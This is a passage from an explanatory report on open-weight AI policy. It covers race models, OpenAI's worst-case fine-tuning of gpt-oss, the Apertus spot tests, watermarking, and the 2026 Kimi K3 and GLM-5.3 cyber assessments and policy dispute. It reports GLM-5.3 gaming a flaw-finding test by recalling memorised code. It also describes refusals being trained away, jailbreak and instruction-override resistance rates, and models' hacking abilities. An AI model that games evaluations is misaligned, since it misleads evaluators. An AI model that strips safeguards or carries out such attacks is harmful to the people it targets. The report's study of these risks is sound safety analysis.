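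Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. It makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and it lets outsiders examine a system's safety, which is useful because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance. He was less convinced that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, since systems built from the same published code might all have the same flaw.

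Bostrom therefore reached different conclusions about different kinds of openness. He favoured sharing safety techniques, as long as this revealed little else, and generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. He thought openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might intensify the race. Publishing science and code seemed beneficial in the short term but risky in the final stages.

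A developer could therefore start out open and close later, but rivals could not then treat its openness as a reliable promise to share. Such a promise matters because developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners, which means lower enmity in the formula. A release that halves the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 leaves the probability of disaster at 20% if it also halves enmity from 0.5 to 0.25. Bostrom did not estimate the size of either change.

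Sharing can also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a leader shares some discoveries with a laggard, which in return agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. A developer who publishes weights for everyone gives up this bargaining power, because rivals get the model whether or not they show restraint.

### When public knowledge calms a race

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since a weaker laboratory may get lucky, and made winning a matter of probability. If the teams' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first team wins with probability

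exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. At m = 0, chance alone decides the race, and as m grows, the results approach those of the original model. At m = 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time.

When capabilities are published, then, some teams discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut safety drastically. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When luck matters more, a team gains less by cutting corners, and closely matched teams that know they are close respond most to this.

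Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small advantages to be less decisive early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work. If so, publishing capabilities is safer at that stage than when the technology is almost complete.

Secrecy can also lead rivals to overestimate each other. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about missile production. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Albert Einstein, who had urged the United States to work on an atomic bomb, later said he would not have done so if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

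The missile case is weaker evidence than it appears. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after discovering its mistake. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe counterexamples. The Soviet Union's public launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 made the United States speed up its programme, and South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Rivals may also misread what they can see. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a precaution by one side can look like aggression to another, and that diplomacy probably cannot entirely prevent this.

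### Rivals that can respond to each other

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can't reward a rival's restraint or punish its haste. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing until each decides to stop for good. If each immediately sees the other stop, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster is certain. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, learning faster can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

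In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the firms can slow down and speed up again, but each sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. A firm that secretly races for a period L gains a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed of safety research relative to racing. If safety research moves at half the speed of racing and firms deploy models six months after developing them, a cheating firm gains a lead of three months of full-speed work before its rival notices.

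Shortening this delay makes restraint easier to sustain when the risk of disaster is moderate. If the risk is low, the firms will not hold back together however short the delay is, and if it is high enough, they can do so even with a long delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could report on progress before deployment, which would disclose it without releasing the models.

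*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a disclosure that could prompt rivals to speed up. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped people fix the flaws, but it also showed competitors how far Anthropic had got. In a numerical example with invented values, a public warning makes the rival speed up 61% of the time. If the laboratory can also report confidentially to those who can fix the problem, this falls to 8%, and the warnings reduce accidents more than six times as much.

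Ding also finds that public warnings reduce the risk of accidents overall if the laboratory is rewarded only for preventing accidents, because it then stays silent when a warning would do more harm than good. There is some evidence that companies react quickly to news of one another's progress. OpenAI reported starting work on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But Ding found no public evidence that Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans.

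### How well the assumptions fit AI development

The original model has one finishing line and one winner, but so far several companies have sold competing AI models at the same time, and none has won outright. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, deny that the competition between the United States and China is a race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast isn't clearly in a competitor's own interest, even if everyone behaves as though it were.

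Other theorists disagree about what happens when coming first brings a large prize. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium instead.

The danger also depends on who publishes, because in the formula the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.2, and it stays at 0.2 if the third team publishes its model and others catch up with it. Most releases today resemble this case, since the best models are closed and the leading open-weight ones trail them by several months. The danger would grow if the leader published its weights,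 or if somebody used a release to overtake the second team. Bostrom's point about computing power implies that a team trying to overtake it would still need a great many chips to train a stronger model.

The assumption that only the winner's safety matters fits open weights poorly, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count too, the risk rose. According to their summary, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), describes an exception to the rule that close races are more dangerous: a wider gap between bitter enemies can increase the risk. None of this covers deliberate misuse, such as fraud or propaganda, which releasing a model can make easier even if the release doesn't affect the race.

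The later formal models with delayed information are closer to how AI companies work now. The companies know their own capabilities and can test a rival's products, but they often can't see its unreleased models. They can also change course. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but thought it would be very hard to enforce. Rivals could not check compliance by waiting for each other's finished models.

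## gpt-oss and Apertus, and what developers test before release

A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so a test can affect the decision to publish only if it is done before release. Many developers check whether the finished model refuses harmful requests, but an attacker can train the refusals away. In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Because of this risk, it first tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model.

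### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which OpenAI made private copies of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not have built a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers compared the altered copies with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, and with open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

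The comparison with o3 was meant to show whether gpt-oss was too dangerous to publish. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's internal rules on severe risks, defines a "High" level of capability that requires strong safeguards before release. In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below this level, so a model weaker than o3 would be below it too.

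In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it scored a point higher. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the altered model and o3 scored about the same on average. The altered model usually scored slightly higher than the other open models, and on most tests at least one of those models already came close to the unaltered gpt-oss. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The altered model scored slightly below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided.

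OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level, and the company published it. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to everyone.

OpenAI trained only its own model towards harm, so the comparison probably exaggerates how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the main open model used for comparison was at first DeepSeek's R1, which the altered gpt-oss generally beat. During the test, Alibaba and Moonshot released stronger models, which reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss without making it any safer. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach the High level in this way even if no single release was a clear step up.

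They say their method estimates the upper limit of misuse. OpenAI's framework is more cautious and treats any single test as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. The company can add safeguards to a closed model when that happens, but with gpt-oss it can only repeat the test, not act on the result. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

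SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang examined the method as outside reviewers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. They also object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss by its own standards and made the release decision without outside oversight.

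### Persuasion and fraud

OpenAI tested the altered copies on only two subjects.

| Subject | What OpenAI tested | Version of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting | Ordinary and altered |
| Hacking | Security challenges and simulated networks | Ordinary and altered |
| Speeding up AI research | Programming and research tasks | Ordinary |
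| Disinformation | Resistance to jailbreaks, in a category shared with abuse and hate | Ordinary |
| Fraud | No separate test; the nearest was on requests about non-violent crime | Ordinary |

The ordinary gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers to 99.3% of the jailbreaks in the category that included disinformation. On a harder set of conversations about non-violent crime, the figure was 69%. Neither result applies to a copy without safeguards. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues cut refusals almost to zero without making the model less capable. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of uncensored copies appeared afterwards. In 2019, by contrast, outside researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda.

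OpenAI chose the subjects based on its framework. The first version included persuasion among the tracked risks, but the company removed it in April 2025. Under the new version, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not specify which ones.

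It probably fails the severity test, because nobody can easily measure the harm from a distorted election in deaths or dollars. Fraud falls short because even the nearly $21 billion in losses from all internet crime that the FBI recorded for 2025 is only about a tenth of the smallest amount that could count as "hundreds of billions". A risk can therefore affect many people and still be too small or too hard to measure for this framework.

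OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists other ways to deal with persuasion: the company's published rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. Opinion on the change was divided. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that dropping persuasion from the framework seemed right.

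OpenAI later brought persuasion back under another name in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four serious risks. OpenAI set capability levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation, which it said might be better handled by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. In August 2026 the company was also rewriting its older framework because of a model's hacking ability, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

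### Rules and investigations once the weights are public

OpenAI can monitor how people use ChatGPT, but not how a propagandist uses a copy of gpt-oss on their own server. Its usage policy still formally applies to that copy, as Meta's did when Chinese military researchers used Llama. OpenAI relies on safeguards like monitoring to address the risk of persuasion, but loses them when it publishes a model's weights.

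Many people use open models through another company that runs them on its own computers, as the makers of the criminal chatbot Kriminal did. That company can filter requests, close accounts and give the model standing instructions that users are not supposed to override. But OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b was worse at following such instructions than o4-mini, a closed model of similar ability. In one test, gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of attempts to override them, compared with 92% for o4-mini.

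Investigators can also look for evidence in what an operation publishes or in its members' use of other products. OpenAI learned about the Chinese campaign that ran DeepSeek and Qwen because one participant also used ChatGPT. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of closed models to infer how people misuse downloaded ones, and they suggest that companies share warnings with each other. These methods may expose an operation after it has begun, but they can't remove its access to the model.

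OpenAI could have tested persuasion before the release much as it tested biology, and Hackenburg and colleagues had already done something similar with a small Llama model. Such a test needs thousands of paid participants, and it would not show how many people a propagandist could reach. OpenAI would probably have found that gpt-oss added little, since closed models will argue for most political positions when asked. Phishing would have been cheaper to test, because researchers can count clicks.

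### Apertus and its spot tests

A Swiss project paid more attention to propaganda. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, built mainly at the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich. The team published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the models and scripts for reconstructing the training data. It used only openly available text, excluded websites whose owners had opted out, and filtered out toxic passages and personal information.

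Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the data was not in English. This language coverage affects its marginal risk. On a test of general knowledge, gpt-oss-120b answered 86% of questions correctly in Spanish but only 62% in Yoruba, a West African language. A propagandist writing in Yoruba therefore has fewer good models to choose from than one writing in Spanish, and would gain more from a new model that handled the language well.

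The Apertus team used standard safety tests and also spot-tested the models by hand, including on disinformation in less common languages and on military tactics. These subjects were sensible, but the spot tests were brief, taking up no more than a page of the main text and two pages of an appendix in a document of more than 110 pages. The team called them qualitative, meaning that people read and judged the answers without scoring them.

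A spot test can reveal a problem but can't measure how common it is. A model that complies with one harmful request in ten would still refuse all ten requests in a test about a third of the time. The Apertus evaluations list no counterpart to OpenAI's worst-case training, so they are better evidence of what an ordinary user might encounter than of what a determined propagandist could do. The marginal risk of military use was probably small, since armies could already download stronger models such as DeepSeek's.

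There was good reason to read answers by hand, because Hernández-Cano and colleagues found faults in existing automatic tests, including a tool that wrongly labelled an answer as toxic. Others can continue their work by searching the training data. A researcher who suspects that Apertus has absorbed a particular propaganda campaign can look for it there, which is impossible with gpt-oss because OpenAI did not publish its data. The team advised against using Apertus without further testing.

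### Taking dangerous material out of the training data

Leaving hazardous material out of the training data holds up better against later retraining than most safeguards do. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data also did no worse on unrelated tasks.

The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made the same cut. The two did about equally well on biology, so the cut had no substantial effect. But a model can learn a fact from the half of the data that remains, so this result is little evidence about the effect of removing a subject completely.

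Filtering is likely to work less well where a dangerous skill overlaps with a useful one, as hacking does with programming. A model that can find and fix a bug has learned much of what it needs to exploit it, and a developer could not remove that ability without ruining the model for programmers.

Persuasion and fraud would be even harder to filter out because they depend on ordinary language. A model learns to persuade from speeches, advertisements, reviews and newspaper columns. Removing all of these would make the model much worse, but removing only known propaganda would leave most of its persuasive skill. In Hackenburg's experiments, models became more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, which a teacher or doctor would also want them to do.

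The operators can also supply the information a filtered model lacks. CopyCop gives its model a news article to rewrite, so the model needs no prior information about the subject. The phishing system that Heiding and colleagues tested searched the web for information about each recipient. Removing personal information from the training data, as the Apertus team did, would make little difference to such a system.

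Filtering training data could still help a little. A developer could leave out working phishing kits or collections of scam scripts, which a novice might otherwise get from the model on request. But someone who already has such material could fine-tune the model on it.

### Why marks on AI-made content can't be enforced

If a developer can't stop a model from writing propaganda, it might at least mark the output so that others can recognise it. A provider can attach a label to a picture file or hide a pattern, called a watermark, in the content itself. To watermark text, the provider can adjust the rule that picks each next word so that it slightly favours certain words, chosen with a secret key.

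Suppose the key marks half of all words as favoured at each step. A person who doesn't know the key would use about 100 favoured words in a 200-word text, usually between 86 and 114. A watermarked text might contain 140, which would almost never happen by chance. Anyone with the key can check for the watermark, though readers don't notice it.

This works on a closed service because the provider runs the rule. People who download the weights can choose a rule without a watermark, just as they can leave the label off a picture. A developer can try to train the pattern into the weights, but users can remove it by fine-tuning or editing the model. People with a lot to hide have the strongest reason to avoid the watermark, so a missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Tse and colleagues warn that unmarked content makes propaganda and phishing harder to recognise and trace.

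Watermarks still help catch people who don't bother to remove them. CopyCop published its chatbot's stray replies as news, so some propagandists would presumably leave a watermark in place too. Researchers can also use watermarks to study how AI-made content spreads. A related technique identifies which published model an altered copy is based on. It can help a hosting site find uncensored versions of gpt-oss, but investigators usually need access to the altered model itself, and a propaganda website contains only articles.

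Marking genuine material avoids the problem of enforcement. OpenAI cited its work with C2PA, a coalition that develops a standard for recording where content came from, among its measures against persuasion. If a broadcaster signs its footage, viewers can check whether a clip that uses its name is genuine, whichever model was used to make a fake. Signing helps less with an article on an invented local news site, because there is no genuine original to compare it with.

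### A framework for deciding what to release

In November 2026 Tse and colleagues tried to turn such considerations into a procedure. Under their framework, a developer judges four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what they could get it to do after altering it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A worst-case test like OpenAI's is a necessary step. They also treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one, because its developer can't supervise it.

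| Zone | Decision |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, if the risk stays acceptable even for uncensored copies |
| Yellow | Limit or stage access, for example by admitting approved researchers first |
| Red | Suspend the release |

Z.ai, which helped write the framework, followed the middle course with GLM-5.3 by letting security firms test the model before Z.ai published the weights. If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, under the framework it can only pass the problem on to hosting sites and the rest of society.

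Unlike OpenAI's 2025 framework, this one includes large-scale persuasion among its "red lines", the outcomes that a developer must not allow. This is unusual, as Zhang notes that nearly all published company policies set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. But Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining their four factors and accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model, so a company that wants to publish could decide that society is resilient enough.

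The framework also covers only models near the frontier, and recommends lighter checks for those well below it. This approach makes sense for biological weapons, where a weak model is little help. It suits propaganda and fraud less well, since CopyCop probably uses a small Llama model and the first WormGPT was reportedly built on GPT-J.

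## Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the 2026 dispute over open weights

CopyCop could produce its propaganda with a small model much less capable than the best closed ones. In the summer of 2026, two Chinese companies announced open-weight models that were nearly as capable as the best, and officials in Washington began to consider restricting them.

The Beijing company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. It said the model was competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5, which Fortune (2026) called the most advanced model widely available at the time. Within three days, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped accepting new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

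Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) gives their number as 2.8 trillion. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory, so most users have to rent the model from a company that hosts it. Willison (2026) found seven companies already offering it through OpenRouter. Under the licence, hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million a year must make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

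Before K3's weights came out, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model jointly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results. One task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. A second test covered flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and K3 in none.

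K3 scored well below the American models in these tests, but the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public gets versions with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker may get more from a weaker model that helps than from a stronger one that refuses, so the difference in scores understates what K3 could add to what attackers can already do.

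### The letter of 24 July and Anthropic's refusal

By then there were reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* adds that the Trump administration had considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation).

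On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Without mentioning China, they argued that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models cheaply, strengthen competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. But they opposed a ban, and asked the government to fund shared datasets and testing tools and to avoid "premature restrictions".

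Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes it as the only leading AI laboratory to decline. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, and others accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build better models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. His second was that someone would use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the model itself would behave dangerously. He proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and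 requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The publicity therefore exaggerated the disagreement. Both sides opposed a ban and wanted targeted laws against the unlawful copying of closed models. But the signatories did not propose compulsory tests, and Amodei rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, since he thought the opposite at least as likely.

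Nearly everyone involved had money at stake. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was preparing to go public after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he denied that this was his aim. The measures he supports would also hold back Chinese competitors. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Amodei wants to keep powerful chips out of China. Hugging Face hosts open models, and Meta and Mistral have published their own. Critics told Axios that Anthropic was poorly placed to accuse others over distillation because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

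OpenAI's decision to sign is harder to explain by its interests, since it depends on closed models. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Three weeks after OpenAI signed, its president, Greg Brockman, responded to a new model from Z.ai by writing that open models with hacking skills near the best would probably make cyber threats grow much faster.

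### GLM-5.3 and its assessments

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), selected security firms could use it under controlled conditions while Z.ai tested it and strengthened its safeguards. The company admitted that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were released.

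On its page for the weights, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had deliberately given the model practice in finding flaws. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai had not planned for the model to become so much better at exploiting them. The article gives these results from Z.ai's tests.

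| Model | Weights | Confirming known flaws (CyberGym) | Exploiting flaws (ExploitBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | Not given | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | Not given | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 83.8% | 78.0% |

UK AISI and CAISI had measured almost the same ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and K3, which lends some support to the other scores. The CyberGym column is weaker evidence about real attacks, since a model scores by crashing a program at an already known flaw. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that when CyberGym's makers looked for new flaws, 759 crashes led to only 9 confirmed flaws.

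CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), followed on 29 September. It found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model could. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. Fasano and colleagues also found its safeguards weak and easy to get round. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but that defenders could benefit too.

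Anthropic was judging a competitor, so an outside test is useful. In October the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Irregular's result puts GLM-5.3 further behind than Anthropic's comparison with Mythos does, probably because getting through a whole network is harder than exploiting one flaw.

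Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in roughly 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. Such tests can exaggerate how well a model would find flaws in a company's private software, which is not in the training data. Closed models also draw on memory in this way, so their scores may be inflated too.

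### How many months open models are behind

Testers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding a closed model that performed about as well as the open one and counting the time between their releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks, and one nearly seven months older on simulated attacks on whole networks.

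Two newer estimates of GLM-5.3's lag are about four months, from CAISI as reported by AsiaOne, and six to seven months, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The estimates for general ability come from three sources. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range from outside data. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers a test from April 2026. The GLM-5.2 figure follows from the release dates in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

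| Open models | Ability | Estimate by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading ones in 2025 | General | UK AISI | 4 to 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | General | CAISI | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | UK AISI | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | CAISI | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Barry | 6 to 7 |

The estimates in the last two rows differ by two or three months for the same model. That is as much as the gap has narrowed since 2025 by UK AISI's estimate, so it is too early to say that the gap is still closing. The estimates also cover only models that outsiders can test, and developers of closed models may have better unreleased ones. UK AISI suspects that it slightly underrated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

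A model's price matters as well as its ability. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

UK AISI considers the gap important because it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws with the best closed models before attackers get a similar model without working safeguards. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a new closed model reveals 1,000 flaws and defenders repair 15% of the remaining ones each month, 522 are left after four months and 321 after seven. An open model released after four months instead of seven would give attackers about 200 more flaws to exploit.

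### Whether open weights help defenders

The July letter argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models. OpenAI's models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, one of the signatories, during a test that went wrong. Hugging Face wanted AI to help investigate, but the safeguards on leading American models hindered this work, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

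This is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct legitimate work and an open model can be useful in an emergency. A closed provider could reduce the problem by vetting defenders in advance, and OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. But a victim who has not registered may not have time to wait for approval.

Z.ai made a similar case, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. This is weaker evidence for publishing weights, because a company can run scans on its own computers without releasing anything. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview closed and gave access to trusted defenders, who, according to Fasano and colleagues, found more than 10,000 flaws. That arrangement leaves out many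 small companies and most foreign ones.

Open weights also help attackers. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that criminals could use a model they run privately to manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in, without any provider seeing them. Mythos is more capable, but few criminals can get access to it. There is less evidence of such attacks in practice. In August the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But open-source agents can also run on closed models, so the case does not show that the attack required open weights.

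Amodei's best counterexample is his fear that a capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Defenders would still be slower if they had the same model. Shevlane and Dafoe worried about weaknesses like this, which are hard to fix. The signatories' argument is plausible for software if repairs are fast, but they gave no reason to think it applies to disease.

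### Restricting lawful users

Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop the people who cause the most concern. As Amodei put it, "Bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." Criminals who have downloaded GLM-5.3 could ignore the ban. It would also deprive companies in Hugging Face's position of a tool they need.

The ban might still slightly hinder criminals if it also covered hosting. K3 is so large that few of them can run it themselves, and the makers of the criminal chatbot Kriminal rented access even to the much smaller Llama 3.3. But if American hosts stopped offering K3, customers could turn to hosts in other countries.

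Compulsory testing has a related weakness, because an American law could make OpenAI test a model before release but could not bind Z.ai in Beijing. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would harm it too. Agreement on hacking looks harder to reach, since governments themselves hack for espionage.

A writer at Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called keeping dangerous models from criminals an unwinnable battle and urged governments to focus on securing their systems. Governments will have to do that in any case, but a restriction that eventually fails can still be worthwhile if it gives defenders several more months, as the invented example suggests.

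Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also opposes a ban, but on the grounds that most capable open models are Chinese and the rest of the world would keep using them if American developers left the field. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to companies, payable only once they publish open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. American researchers could then develop safeguards that are hard to remove, and share them with China.

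That could improve the models most people use. It would do less to stop criminals, who could pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Hedlin's plan would therefore help against deliberate misuse mainly if the new safeguards work and Chinese developers adopt them too.

### Power in a few hands

The signatories also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and an outage in 2026 supported that warning. According to Axios, the US government imposed export controls after a disagreement over a security flaw, which took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Customers who depended on those models had no way to keep running them, as they could have done with downloaded weights.

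But open weights spread power less widely than the letter suggests. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a model like K3, and running one takes a large number of chips, which mostly come from Nvidia. A small business that uses K3 will usually rent it from a host, though it can change hosts without changing models, which is impossible with Claude.

Much of this benefit does not depend on publishing the most dangerous models. A hospital that wants to keep its records private, or a firm that wants cheaper help with contracts, does not need a model that can take over a company network. Amodei's position is consistent with this, since he welcomes open models that pass safety tests. But programming and hacking skills overlap, so a rule that blocked GLM-5.3 would also deprive ordinary programmers of a cheap, capable model.

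### Irreversible releases and secret models

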